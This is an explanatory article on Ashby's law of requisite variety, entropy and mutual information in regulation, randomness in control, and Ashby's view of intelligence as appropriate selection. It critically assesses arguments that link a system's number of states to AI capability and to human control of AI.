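# Number of states, capability and intelligence in arguments about AI

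## Variety, regulation and Ashby's law

In cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, the variety of a system is the number of distinguishable states it can take. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proved the law of requisite variety, a theorem that sets a limit on how far anything can hold a result steady against outside disturbances.

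Writers on artificial intelligence have used the law to argue both that AI has too few states to match human intelligence and that it will have too many for people to control. *Only T3-AI can reach human-level intelligence* (Nikolić, 2015) argued that AI of the usual design has too few states to cope with an adult human's life, and so cannot reach human-level intelligence. *The Queen's Dilemma*, an online essay about a human and an AI who share one side of a chess game, cites the law as a reason to expect basic limits on human control over more capable systems. *Requisite Variety*, another online essay, argues that people will have to think much faster or give up control. These conclusions could both be true, since the first compares machines with the world and the second compares people with machines. But each needs an argument linking the number of states a system has to how well it does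 things. A reader of *The Queen's Dilemma* asked its author to explain that link. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) infers from the law, in a single sentence, that capability is ultimately "a function of state-space coverage".

### Counting states

Ashby uses "variety" to mean either the number of distinct elements in a set or the base-2 logarithm of that number, measured in bits. The string c, b, c, a, c, c, a, b, c, b, b, a has twelve letters and a variety of three. A pack of cards has a variety of 52, or 5.7 bits. If all the elements are alike, the variety is one, or zero bits.

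Logarithms are useful for systems made of independent parts, because the parts' numbers of states multiply while their bits add. In one of Ashby's exercises, a farmer can distinguish eight breeds of chick but not their sex, while his wife can distinguish their sex but not their breed. Together they can sort chicks into 8 × 2 = 16 kinds, which in bits is 3 + 1 = 4. Similarly, cars that come in 10 ages, 8 horsepowers and 12 colours come in 960 types, or 3.3 + 3.0 + 3.6 = 9.9 bits. The number of states therefore grows very quickly as parts are added. Thirty on-off switches have more than a billion joint settings, and ten more switches multiply that by about a thousand.

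Multiplying the numbers of states of a machine's components gives the number of states of the whole only if the components vary independently. British traffic lights have three lamps, each lit or unlit, which makes eight possible combinations. The lights use only four of them, so their variety is two bits instead of three. Ashby calls such a shortfall a constraint. The product is therefore an upper limit, and the machine's actual number of states may be lower. The count also depends on which distinctions the observer makes. A two-armed semaphore with eight positions per arm has 64 settings for a person who can tell the arms apart, and 36 for a person too far away to do so.

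### Disturbances and responses

The simplest example of regulation in Ashby's book is a water-bath with a thermostat. The temperature is the essential variable, the quantity that has to stay within an acceptable range, here 36 to 37°C. A disturbance is anything that would push the temperature out of that range if nothing countered it, such as a cold draught or a cold object dropped into the water. The regulator is the machinery that responds to disturbances.

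Ashby suggests that a buyer choosing between two such baths expose both to similar disturbances for a day and then compare the temperature records. If one record wanders and the other is almost flat, the flat one belongs to the better bath, because nobody could work out from it what had happened to the water that day. Good regulation stops variety in the disturbances from reaching the essential variable.

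To find out how much of it a regulator can stop, he drops the machinery and turns the problem into a game between two players, D (for disturbance) and R (for regulator). They play on an outcome table, which gives the result of every pair of moves:

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | b | a | c |
| **2** | a | c | b |
| **3** | c | b | a |

D moves first and picks a row. R sees the row and then picks a column. The letter where they cross is the outcome, and R wins if it is an *a*. On this table R can always win, by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R could also force a *b* every time, or a *c*. So if a third party names the target and R obeys, that party controls the outcome whatever D does, which is how regulation and control are connected.

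It is important that R moves second, knowing which row D chose. If R had to choose a column without knowing the row, and D chose rows evenly at random, R would win one game in three.

### The law and its proof

Most tables are less kind to the regulator. This one, which is Ashby's with its columns in a different order, has nine disturbances and three responses:

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | k | f | f |
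| **2** | f | k | e |
| **3** | a | m | k |
| **4** | b | b | b |
| **5** | c | c | q |
| **6** | m | h | h |
| **7** | d | j | d |
| **8** | j | a | p |
| **9** | h | l | n |

Ashby's law assumes that no letter appears twice in the same column, though letters may repeat along a row. If R sticks to one response, every change in the disturbance therefore changes the outcome, so R has to keep adjusting. Suppose R fixes a strategy, with one response for each row, and D plays every row at least once. What is the smallest number of different outcomes that can result?

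The nine rows must end in at least three different outcomes. Each outcome appears at most once in each of the three columns, so it appears at most three times in the whole table. At most three rows can therefore end in the same outcome, and nine rows need at least three outcomes.

The same argument works for any number of disturbances and responses. If there are D disturbances and R responses, each outcome can be used in at most R rows, so there must be at least D/R outcomes, rounded up. Ashby's proof goes down the table row by row. With three columns, the regulator can take *k* from the first column in row 1, from the second in row 2 and from the third in row 3. By row 4 the regulator has used the *k* in every column and must take a new letter.

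Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. Write V_D, V_R and V_O for the varieties, in bits, of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes. Then

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R.

For the nine-row table, the floor is 3.2 − 1.6 = 1.6 bits, or log₂ 3. With V_D fixed, the only way to lower the floor is to raise V_R, which Ashby expressed as "variety can destroy variety".

If only one outcome is acceptable, the regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. Often more than one outcome is acceptable. If three are, the regulator needs only a third as many responses. The number of responses needed therefore depends on how much the outcome may vary as well as on the number of disturbances.

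Ashby's law is a mathematical theorem rather than a law of physics, as *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) points out. Ashby compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square and three cannot, and concluded that no new device or circuit could ever overthrow it. Because it is a theorem, it contains no information about any real machine or overseer until somebody supplies a table of disturbances, responses and outcomes, which only observation can provide. Ashby did not always supply one. A few pages after the comparison with the square, he writes that by the law Hitler's power to regulate Germany was only one man-power, but he gives no such table for Germany and concedes that the future would have to test the claim.

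### When outcomes repeat

The simple bound is false without the condition on columns, which is easy to overlook. Another of Ashby's tables has five disturbances and four responses, and R's target is the outcome *a*. Response γ produces *a* against the first four disturbances, and response β produces it against the fifth. Two responses therefore hold the outcome constant against all five disturbances, where D/R would have required at least three different outcomes. The bound fails because *a* occurs four times in the γ column, so when R plays γ, it makes no difference which of those four disturbances occurs.

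The repair is simple. Suppose an outcome may occur up to k times in a column. Then it can serve up to k rows per response instead of one, and the same argument gives

V_O ≥ V_D − log k − V_R,

with the logarithm again to base 2. (The printed book has "log V_R" at the end, a slip, since V_R is already a logarithm.) Take sixteen disturbances, two responses, and columns in which each outcome occurs four times. The uncorrected law would put the floor at 4 − 1 = 3 bits, or eight outcomes. The corrected floor is 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 bit, or two outcomes. In this example the environment removes two bits of variety before the regulator has done anything, and the regulator's own choice can remove only one more.

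Physically, log k represents anything that makes different disturbances harmless or equivalent without any action, such as a lid and thick insulation on the water-bath. Ashby's example of a passive defence is the tortoise's shell, which reduces all kinds of blows and bites to much the same negligible effect on the animal inside. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014), which applies the law to the ageing body, has a separate term for such buffering and subtracts it from the floor in the same way.

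Repeats occur in ordinary cases. If an inspector records only whether the temperature was acceptable, there are two possible outcomes, so with three or more disturbances every column must contain a repeat and the simple form of the law does not apply. The corrected form does apply, but it may not rule anything out. If doing nothing is good enough against 90 disturbances out of 100, then k is at least 90, and for a regulator with two responses the bound falls below one outcome.

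Nikolić paraphrases Ashby's law as saying that a successful controller must have at least as many states as the system it controls. Wang and colleagues state the theorem in nearly the same way, with no condition on the outcome table. Both versions compare the controller with everything the controlled system might do, but the theorem concerns only the disturbances that would each spoil the result in a different way, which is a much smaller set. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022) gives a more careful version that counts only environmental behaviours "that require distinct responses from the system".

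*Requisite Variety* defines its central term with the same care, although its conclusion about AI is sweeping. It defines the requisite variety of a set of disturbances as the size of the smallest set of responses that contains an adequate response to each disturbance. The essay's example is a robot vacuum cleaner in a flat with four rooms. Each button on the remote control sends it to one particular room, so a remote with three buttons is useless to the owner, which is clear without knowing what the buttons do. That is true of this remote, but a single button that made the machine clean every room in turn would reduce the requisite variety from four to one without any change to the flat.

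### A floor on the outcomes

Ashby's law gives a necessary condition for successful regulation. A regulator with too few responses must let some variety through, but the law does not determine what happens when it has enough.

In the nine-row table, the floor is three outcomes, but the best R can do is five: *k* for the first three rows, *b* for row 4, *c* for row 5, *h* for rows 6 and 9, and *j* for rows 7 and 8. Row 4 offers only *b*, which occurs nowhere else, and neither of the letters in row 5 occurs in any other row, so each of those rows adds an outcome. R can reach the floor of three on a different table of the same size, made by stacking three copies of the small three-by-three game and giving each copy its own three letters. R has the same number of responses in both tables. The results differ because the tables are arranged differently, which a count of states does not show.

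A regulator with plenty of responses does not necessarily use them well. If R in the small game answers 1 with α, 2 with β and 3 with γ, it uses all three responses and reacts to every change in D's play. But the outcomes are *b*, *c* and *a*, so all of D's variety reaches them, as it would if R did nothing. R has paired the responses with the wrong moves, and having more responses to choose from would not in itself correct this.

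A different mistake is to answer 1 with α, 2 with γ and 3 with β. The outcome is then *b* every time, so its variety is zero bits, the lowest possible, yet R loses every game. A thermostat that holds the bath at a steady 50°C fails in the same way. V_O measures constancy, but Ashby notes that a good thermostat must also hold the temperature at the desired value.

An exercise in the book illustrates how loose the condition can be. An insect's optic nerve has a hundred fibres, each carrying up to twenty bits a second, so the nerve can carry two thousand bits a second. The insect faces ten dangers, each of which may or may not be present in any given second, which amounts to at most ten bits a second. The nerve's capacity is at least two hundred times that, so the law does not rule out a complete defence, but the insect may still get eaten because it misreads a shadow or jumps the wrong way.

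Some recent writers do build this into their use of the term. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, treat requisite variety as one of four things an agent needs to be in control, alongside the ability to set goals, a working loop of sensing and acting, and subsystems whose goals fit together. Under variety they include how often a system can intervene and whether its decision-making will use the power it has. Wang and colleagues also qualify their claim when they discuss design. They say that a small set of tools that an agent can combine flexibly may be more useful than a large set it uses rigidly, and that an agent with a very large range of possible outputs has to use resources to search them. These points are sensible, but they undercut the earlier sentence about state-space coverage, because having many possible outputs is different from being able to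 find the right one, and the law does not measure that ability.

### Entropy and mutual information

A count of states ignores how often each state occurs. A disturbance that arrives once a century adds as much to V_D as one that arrives every morning. Entropy corrects for this. It is the average uncertainty about a variable, and for a variable X whose values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

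H(X) = p₁ log(1/p₁) + p₂ log(1/p₂) + …,

in bits if the logarithms are to base 2. Suppose that in the small game D plays row 1 half the time and rows 2 and 3 a quarter of the time each. The entropy of D's move is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. Had the three rows been equally likely it would have been 1.58 bits, the logarithm of three. In general, entropy equals the logarithm of the number of states when all are equally likely and is smaller otherwise, so *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) can treat it as the variety of a random variable. Ashby proved the law in this form too, with an extra term for a regulator that responds partly at random.

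Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. It is the number of bits by which knowing the second reduces, on average, the uncertainty about the first:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Suppose R cannot see the rows any more and has only a lamp, which is on when D has played row 1 and off otherwise. Before looking, R is uncertain by 1.5 bits. Half the time the lamp is on and no uncertainty remains. The other half it is off, rows 2 and 3 are equally likely, and one bit remains. The average remainder is 0.5 bits, so the mutual information between D's move and the lamp is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit.

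R loses some games because it lacks the remaining half bit. It can play β when the lamp is on and α when it is off, which gives *a* against rows 1 and 2 and *c* against row 3. This wins three games in four, and no other use of the lamp does better. If R can see the row itself, the mutual information between D's move and R's response can rise to the full 1.5 bits, and R can win every time. The outcome is then always *a*, so the mutual information between D's move and the outcome is zero, as it would be for a water-bath with a perfectly flat record. Ashby compares this to a fencer without armour, who has to watch every movement of the opponent's blade and parry each one. After a successful duel, the fencer's blood volume is about what it would have been without the duel.

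## Why a random system with many states regulates nothing

Ashby's fencer survives because he matches each parry to a particular thrust. A fencer who waved the sword at random might make as many different movements but would soon be hit. The Principia Cybernetica Web glossary entry *Law of Requisite Variety* gives two readings of the law. On the first, a system with more variety is better able to regulate its surroundings, so the two fencers should do equally well. On the second, the available information limits how much appropriate selection a system can perform, so the random fencer, who uses no information, should do worse. Ashby's proof of the law for entropies supports the second reading.

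### The entropy form of the law

Ashby's condition on the outcome table was that no outcome appears twice in the same column. Anyone who knows which column R played can therefore work back from the outcome to the disturbance, and must be at least as uncertain about the outcome as about the disturbance:

H(O|R) ≥ H(D|R).

The joint uncertainty about two variables equals the uncertainty about one of them plus whatever uncertainty about the other remains after that. The order makes no difference, so

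H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R).

By the condition on columns, putting H(O|R) in place of H(D|R) cannot make the right-hand side smaller:

H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(O|R).

Learning R's response cannot, on average, make anybody less certain of the outcome. H(O|R) is therefore no larger than H(O), and

H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(O).

Subtracting H(R) from both sides gives the law:

H(O) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

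(The online edition of the book has the uncertainty of the outcome given D where this line has H(R|D). It is a misprint, since Ashby goes straight on to consider the case where H(R|D) is zero.)

H(R) measures how much R's responses vary, and H(R|D) measures how much they would still vary if D kept playing the same row. The difference is the part of the variation that depends on the disturbance. As *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* points out, this is the mutual information between the two, so the law becomes

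H(O) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R).

I(D;R) is at most H(R), and equals it only if the disturbance completely determines R's response. Variation in R that is unrelated to D does not lower the minimum uncertainty of the outcomes. If R is independent of D, I(D;R) is zero and the outcomes are at least as uncertain as the disturbances, however many responses R has.

Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers bring in reports, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours at two bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, about a seventeenth of the enemy's ten million. If every manoeuvre needs its own answer, the general cannot achieve complete regulation, however many different things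 the army can do. Even perfect reports would not be enough, because the general can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day.

Wang and colleagues state the law in terms of the number of states, but they also give a version that uses channel capacity instead of the regulator's variety. The two quantities can differ greatly, since a controller with a million internal states and no sensor has a variety of about 20 bits but a channel capacity of zero.

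### Five ways to play one game

The three-by-three game from Ashby's book shows the difference on a small scale. Suppose D plays the three rows equally often, so that H(D) is 1.58 bits, and R wants the outcome *a*. Here are five ways for R to play:

| R's replies to rows 1, 2, 3 | H(R) | I(D;R) | Outcomes | H(O) | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β, α, γ | 1.58 | 1.58 | *a, a, a* | 0 | all |
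| any column, at random | 1.58 | 0 | *a*, *b* or *c*, at random | 1.58 | one in three |
| α, α, α | 0 | 0 | *b, a, c* | 1.58 | one in three |
| α, β, γ | 1.58 | 1.58 | *b, c, a* | 1.58 | one in three |
| α, γ, β | 1.58 | 1.58 | *b, b, b* | 0 | none |

The matched regulator at the top and the random one below it each play every column a third of the time, so they have the same variety and the same entropy. Nobody could tell them apart from a list of their moves alone. But the random regulator wins no more often than a player who always chooses α and so has no variety.

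The player who answers α, β, γ has as much mutual information with D as the winner has, and still lets all of D's variety through. The proof explains how this can happen. On this table H(O|R) and H(D|R) are equal, so the only slack comes from the step that replaced H(O|R) with H(O), and the size of that slack is the mutual information between response and outcome. That gives an exact equation:

H(O) = H(D) − I(D;R) + I(O;R).

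For the α, β, γ player, *b* always occurs with α, *c* with β and *a* with γ, so the outcome identifies R's move. The last term is therefore 1.58 bits, which cancels everything R gained by watching D. R reaches the floor only when the outcome gives no information about R's move.

*Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* calls H(R|D) the lack of "requisite knowledge", meaning knowledge of which action suits which disturbance. That name is too strong, because H(R|D) depends only on how consistently R responds to each disturbance, not on whether the response is right. It is zero for the α, β, γ player, but also for the player in the bottom row who never wins.

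### The share of strategies that work

A strategy for R is a choice of one column for each of the three rows, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 strategies. Exactly one always gives *a*. Six give *a* for two of the rows, twelve for one, and eight for none.

Six of the 27 ways of responding use a different column for every row and so have the full 1.58 bits of mutual information. One of these always wins, two never win because one holds the outcome at *b* and the other at *c*, and three win one game in three. Picking one of the six at random would win a third of the time on average, the same as picking columns at random. Responding to the disturbance doesn't help on average if the way of responding is unrelated to the target.

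Larger tables of the same kind, with n rows and n columns and each letter once in every row and column, have nⁿ strategies, only one of which always gives *a*. As the numbers of disturbances and responses grow together, the chance that a randomly chosen regulator works falls from 1 in 4 for the two-by-two table to 1 in 256 for the four-by-four and 1 in 10 billion for the ten-by-ten.

Adding responses alone can improve R's best strategy without improving the average one. If R has only α and β, there are eight strategies and none of them always wins, because the *a* in row 3 is in the γ column. Adding γ raises the number of strategies to 27, one of which always wins. But the average over all strategies is one win in three both before and after, so the value of the extra response depends on whether R, or whoever designed R, can find the strategy that always wins.

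In some tables, a random strategy is much more likely to succeed. If 90 out of 100 responses work against each of ten disturbances, a strategy picked at random works against all ten about 35% of the time. Increasing the number of responses to 1,000 doesn't change that figure if 900 of them work against each disturbance, because the proportion that work is the same.

### Constant at the wrong value

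The player in the bottom row of the table of five has the same fault as the thermostat that holds the bath at 50°C, and no formula made of entropies would detect it. An entropy depends on the probabilities of the outcomes, but not on which outcome has which probability. Swapping *a* and *b* throughout the outcome table would leave every entropy and every mutual information unchanged, but the perfect regulator would then never win.

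*Towards Quantum Cybernetics* makes the same objection to measuring control in physics by entropy reduction. The paper recommends using a cost function instead, which scores each result by how bad it is. In the three-by-three game, the obvious cost function assigns zero to *a* and one to any other result, so the average cost is the share of games lost. The paper also observes that a controller needs the desirable states to be reachable, and that the number of reachable states is itself irrelevant.

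### What feedback adds to acting blind

Ashby's proof assumed that no response reduces variety by itself. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, dropped that assumption, and their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), gives a fuller proof of the result. A system starts in some state X, a controller performs an action C, and the system ends in state X′. The measure of success is the fall in entropy, ΔH = H(X) − H(X′). An open-loop controller acts without measuring the state, as a hand brake does, so I(X;C) is zero. A closed-loop controller measures first and acts on what it finds, which is feedback. The theorem is

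ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C),

where ΔH_open is the largest fall in entropy that any action can produce blind, taken over every possible set of starting probabilities.

The theorem holds because, whenever a closed-loop controller chooses a particular action, it does what a blind controller would do if it always chose that action and began with a narrower range of states. It therefore cannot remove more than ΔH_open from that narrower range. Averaged over all the actions, the narrowing is I(X;C) bits. If every action only rearranges the states, ΔH_open is zero and the theorem reduces to the bound that Ashby's proof gives. If some action reduces variety even when chosen blindly, ΔH_open takes the place of log k in his corrected law.

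Touchette and Lloyd illustrate this with a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and a controller that can either flip it or leave it alone. Without a sensor, the controller can't reduce the uncertainty, because flipping an unknown bit leaves it unknown. With a perfect sensor, the controller gains one bit of information and can remove one bit of entropy. It flips every 1 and leaves every 0, so the bit always ends as 0. With a sensor that errs 11% of the time, the controller gains half a bit of information and removes half a bit of entropy.

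If the controller had a third action that always set the bit to 0, it would need no sensor. So a fall in entropy is not in itself evidence that a controller used any information.

A sensor that is always wrong also carries a full bit of information, since anyone who knew about the fault could reverse the reading. If the target is 0 and the controller does not reverse the reading, it flips every 0 and leaves every 1, so the bit always ends as 1. Touchette and Lloyd define a controller's efficiency as the entropy it removes beyond what blind control can remove, divided by the information it gathers. This controller's efficiency is 1, the maximum. Touchette and Lloyd call the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite for control, and suggest that other applications may need other measures, such as the distance from a target.

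They also prove that a controller that cannot observe the system never reduces entropy more by choosing its actions at random than by always taking the best single action. Random choices can easily increase entropy. Suppose the bit is 0 nine times in ten, so its entropy is 0.47 bits. Leaving it alone keeps the entropy at 0.47 bits, but tossing a coin to decide whether to flip it raises the entropy to 1 bit. This random controller has twice as many responses as one that does nothing, but it makes the bit less predictable.

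By the theorem, each bit of information allows at most one bit of extra control, provided the extra is measured from the right baseline. *Proof Explained*, an online walk-through of the theorem, gives an example in which a computer holds a five-bit string and the controller submits a guess. If the guess is right, the string becomes 00000. If it is wrong, the computer replaces the string with one of the other 31, chosen at random. The best change a blind controller can achieve in this game is zero, which happens when it is certain of the string from the start.

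Now suppose that two strings are equally likely. A controller that can tell them apart removes the one bit of uncertainty. A blind controller guesses wrong half the time and ends with 3.48 bits, 2.48 more than it started with. From this starting point, one bit of information has made a difference of 3.48 bits. The theorem still holds because it compares the one bit removed by the informed controller with 0 + 1, where 0 is the most a blind controller can remove from any starting point and 1 is the bit of information.

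Information can also reduce uncertainty by much less than the theorem allows. In a milder version of the game, a wrong guess leaves the string as it was, and a blind controller can remove at most one bit of uncertainty. A controller that sees four of the five bits and guesses that the last is a 1 cuts the uncertainty from 5 bits to 2.83. The theorem implies from this 2.17-bit reduction that the controller had at least 1.17 bits of information, when it actually had four.

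In an unstable system, a controller needs information just to keep uncertainty from growing. Touchette and Lloyd simulated the logistic map, a rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with r·x·(1 − x). With r at 3.7825 the sequence is chaotic, and the gap between two nearby starting values grows by a factor of about 1.5 per step, which adds 0.59 bits of uncertainty. The controller tries to hold x near one value with small changes to r, but every setting it uses spreads the values out. ΔH_open is therefore about −0.59, and the controller has to gather at least 0.59 bits per step to offset this. In simulations with about 10,000 trajectories, the region in which the controller held x was never narrower than the theorem allows. Its width was close to the minimum when the sensor reported which small interval x was in, and clearly larger when the sensor added random noise.

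### Games with hidden moves

The result about random actions assumes that the probabilities facing the controller stay the same whatever it does. An opponent who studies the controller breaks that assumption, and randomness then becomes useful.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same moment. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player who always shows heads, or follows any other pattern that the opponent can work out, may lose every round. A player who tosses the coin wins half the rounds on average against any opponent. The toss contains no information about what the opponent will do, but it works because the opponent can't predict it. It stops working if the opponent sees the coin before choosing.

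A similar change to Ashby's game has the same effect. Suppose R has to choose a column first, and D then picks a row. If D can predict the column, D can always avoid the one *a* in it, and R never wins. If R chooses at random and in secret, R wins one game in three whatever D does. This is better than never winning, but it isn't regulation in Ashby's sense, since R still loses two games out of three. With ten rows and ten columns, R wins only one game in ten, so adding states on both sides lowers R's guaranteed win rate.

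In hide-and-seek, a random system with many states does do better than one with few. If there are n hiding places and the seeker may look in one, a hider who chooses at random escapes with probability (n − 1)/n, which is 50% with two places and 99% with a hundred. The hider doesn't need to know where the seeker will look, because with many places nearly every combination of hiding place and search is safe. But the hider does need to be unpredictable, because having a hundred hiding places doesn't help someone who always uses the same one.

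### Randomness in place of memory

Randomness can also help when there is no opponent. In *The role of randomness in cybernetic systems*, Gaines (1974) considered a regulator that receives a single signal, which is on when the system performs acceptably and off otherwise. The system has some good states that it stays in if left alone, and from any other state some sequence of inputs leads to them. The regulator isn't given the state or the sequence.

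No regulator with a fixed rule and a finite number of states can solve every problem of this kind. For any such regulator, one can build a system in which every input except the one the regulator gives would solve the problem at once. Gaines calls such a system a frustration automaton. Gold had shown that a regulator with a fixed rule and unlimited memory can solve all these problems, and Gaines showed that a random regulator with only two states can too.

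One design that works has a searching state, in which the regulator gives inputs at random, and a resting state, in which it leaves the system alone. Whenever the signal is on, the regulator tosses a coin to decide whether to stop searching and rest. If the signal goes off again, it resumes searching. In a finite system, random inputs will eventually lead to a good state, and the regulator will eventually rest there. Because its inputs are random, it cannot get stuck repeating the same mistake in a loop, as a fixed rule can.

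This regulator's responses still depend on the state of the system, though only through one bit at a time. That bit is the signal, which determines when the regulator stops. Without the signal, the regulator would leave the good states as readily as it entered them. Because it tries responses at random, it doesn't need a memory of earlier attempts.

Random search needs no record of past attempts, but it is slow when a system has many states. Gaines discusses a combination lock with N internal states, which opens after the right sequence of binary inputs and returns to the start after any wrong one. A fixed sequence that is certain to open it must contain at least 2^(N−1) inputs, and random inputs open it after about 2^N on average. With 11 states, these numbers are 1,024 and about 2,000, so the random method takes about twice as many inputs. With 41 states, they are about one trillion and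 two trillion, which makes both methods impractical.

Random actions sometimes work because the system's own dynamics move it toward the desired state. Gaines's example is a bowl of sand with an uneven surface. A controller with a fine probe could push down the high grains one by one, but it would need to know where they were and would have to store an enormous plan. Tapping the bowl at random is easier and requires only a signal when the sand is level enough. Tapping works because gravity turns many different uneven surfaces into nearly the same flat one. In Touchette and Lloyd's terms, it reduces entropy blindly, without information about where the grains are. Shaking a box of jigsaw pieces is just as random but does not assemble the puzzle, because gravity does not move the pieces toward their correct places.

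In another of his examples, several identical machines compete for a resource that only one can use at a time. If more than one claims it, all the claims fail. Machines that start in the same state and follow the same fixed rule will always all claim or all hold back, however complex the rule is. If two machines each toss a coin to decide whether to claim, exactly one claims in half the rounds. The coins help by making the machines differ, and each coin needs only two states to do that.

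Gaines also found that people can mistake randomness for skill. He and his colleagues built a box with two lamps and two keys and asked people to press the key under whichever lamp was about to light. Each press lit one of the lamps at random. None of the players realised this, and most came up with elaborate theories of how the box worked. A behavioural scientist who played for half an hour got more than 20 points ahead, reported finding a good strategy, and then tried others in the hope of doing better. The score fell below zero and kept falling even after the scientist went back to the first strategy. The scientist concluded that the box was modelling its opponent's play and rearranging itself to win.

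One of his formal results shows how such theories grow. He imagined an observer who always fits the smallest deterministic machine that reproduces everything seen so far. If the observed system is itself deterministic and finite, the model stops growing once it is as large as the system. If the system is random, like the box with two lamps, the expected number of states in the model after N observations can be at least N − log₂N − 1. After 1,024 flashes, this lower bound is 1,013 states, yet the model predicts the next flash no better than a coin toss.

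## Selection, optimization power and intelligence

Gaines's imagined observer ends up with a model of more than a thousand states that is no use for picking the right key. A player who knew in advance which lamp would light could win every round with only two responses. Ashby called this ability to pick "selection", measured it separately, and came to think that intelligence consists of it. Later writers on AI have proposed other measures, in particular optimization power and universal intelligence. Unlike a count of states, all of these measures depend on how well a system's results serve some goal.

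### Selection as a fall in variety

Ashby measured selection by how much it reduces the variety of a set of possibilities. A pack of 52 cards has a variety of 5.7 bits, so picking out one particular card takes 5.7 bits of selection. This can be done in stages, for example by first naming the suit, which takes two bits and leaves 13 cards. Three more bits would not be enough to identify the card, because five bits can distinguish only 32 possibilities. Ashby called this limit absolute, whatever method or machine does the selecting.

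Several selectors can each make part of a selection. In one of Ashby's examples, a husband decides that the new car must cost less than £1,000, his wife narrows the choice to two models, and a coin decides between them. The coin reduces two possibilities to one just as a considered decision would, so a fall in variety does not by itself show good judgment. Appropriate selection means keeping the possibilities that serve a goal. Someone who draws a card blindly from a pack reduces 52 possibilities to one, but if the goal is the ace of spades, the draw succeeds one time in 52.

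The amount of selection also depends on the set of alternatives. Ashby asks how much design goes into a penny stamp. If the stamp consists of 15,000 dots, each at one of ten intensities, choosing its form takes about 49,800 bits. If the Queen picks it from three submitted designs, her choice takes 1.6 bits. Both answers are right because they measure different choices rather than a property of the stamp. Ashby says we cannot measure how much design an object contains without reference to what it might have been.

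A large set of possibilities also doesn't mean that much selection has taken place. Another of his exercises concerns machines that pass from state to state by a fixed rule. A machine with three states has 27 possible rules, and eight of them have no equilibrium, meaning no state that the machine stays in once it gets there. Requiring the rule to be one of those eight takes 4.75 − 3 = 1.75 bits of selection. For a machine with 100 states, the set of possible rules has a variety of 664 bits, but the same requirement takes only 1.45 bits, because more than a third of the rules meet it.

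### Intelligence as appropriate selection

At the end of his book, Ashby suggests that solving a problem is largely and perhaps entirely a matter of appropriate selection. Solving a puzzle about how many apples John has in his sack means selecting one number from all possible numbers. A child asked to name a common object in an intelligence test must select the right word from all the words the child knows. Ashby wrote that if a machine persistently gave correct answers to difficult problems of this kind, we could hardly deny that it was showing the behavioural equivalent of high intelligence.

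In 1956 he described this as "not impossible". In 1961, in *What is an intelligent machine?*, he said outright that the intelligent processes are the goal-seeking ones that show high power of appropriate selection, and that people and computers show it in the same way.

In the dictionary entry *Intelligence*, Krippendorff credits Ashby with the definition but argues that it covers only half of the subject. The other half is drawing the distinctions in the first place. Answering a multiple-choice question with five options takes a selection of 2.3 bits, but the person who wrote the question has already supplied the options. An inventor usually has no such list, so Krippendorff also counts innovation and unconventional perspectives as intelligence, though a standard test would miss them.

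This is a fair objection to the tests but a weaker one to Ashby's definition, since one can describe an inventor as selecting from the set of all possible devices. But that set is so large that the description doesn't explain how anyone finds a good device in it. Ashby thought a machine could get its possibilities from a random source.

### The mechanical chess player

Ashby published *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* in 1952 and raised the same question at that year's Macy conference, one of a series of meetings of early cyberneticists. If the designer has to tell the machine which moves are good, the machine is limited to the designer's knowledge of chess. Ashby proposed using a random source, such as a Geiger counter, to generate ways of playing, and having the machine keep those that win.

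The random source needs no knowledge of chess. In a later essay, quoted in TIME's *Science* column, he remarks that any random sequence, "if long enough, will contain all the answers". In *Intelligence Amplification*, Krippendorff describes the general design. One system generates alternatives, another tests them against a criterion set from outside, and the two exchange information until an alternative passes. The designer must supply the criterion but need not know the alternatives.

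Ashby uses "random" to mean unrelated to the problem at hand. He points out that a thousand digits of π, though completely determined, would serve well for assigning treatments to agricultural plots, because they have nothing to do with the peculiarities of the plots. A random source likewise cannot favour good chess over bad, so everything that makes the machine play well has to come from the selector.

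Random search is slow, as with Gaines's combination lock, because a long enough random sequence contains the wrong answers as well as the right ones, and there are far more wrong ones. If one strategy in 2²⁰ is good enough, the machine will try about a million on average before it finds one. The selector learns almost nothing from each failure, because failure was nearly certain. The results of all the trials together carry about 21 bits on average, which is roughly the selection required. A test that showed which half of the strategies contained the good one would need only 20 trials, as in Ashby's example of searching the universe for a single atom.

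In chess, it also takes several hundred games to tell with any confidence that a strategy wins 55% of the time and not 50%.

Another objection, that the designer is still responsible for the result because the designer chose the criterion, is true, but a criterion can be much simpler than the play that satisfies it. The rule for checkmate takes only a few lines, and people who know it perfectly may play terribly. Chess is a favourable case because success is easy to test. For a question such as which economic policy to adopt, a reliable test of success may be about as hard to find as the answer.

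DeepMind's AlphaZero settled the original question in 2017. It started with the rules of chess and random play, and after millions of games against itself it was stronger than any human and than Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. It used the results of its games to make many small adjustments to a neural network, each building on the earlier ones, rather than waiting for chance to produce a complete good strategy. This gave it far more information from each game than it would have got by only passing or failing a whole strategy.

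### A ceiling set by information

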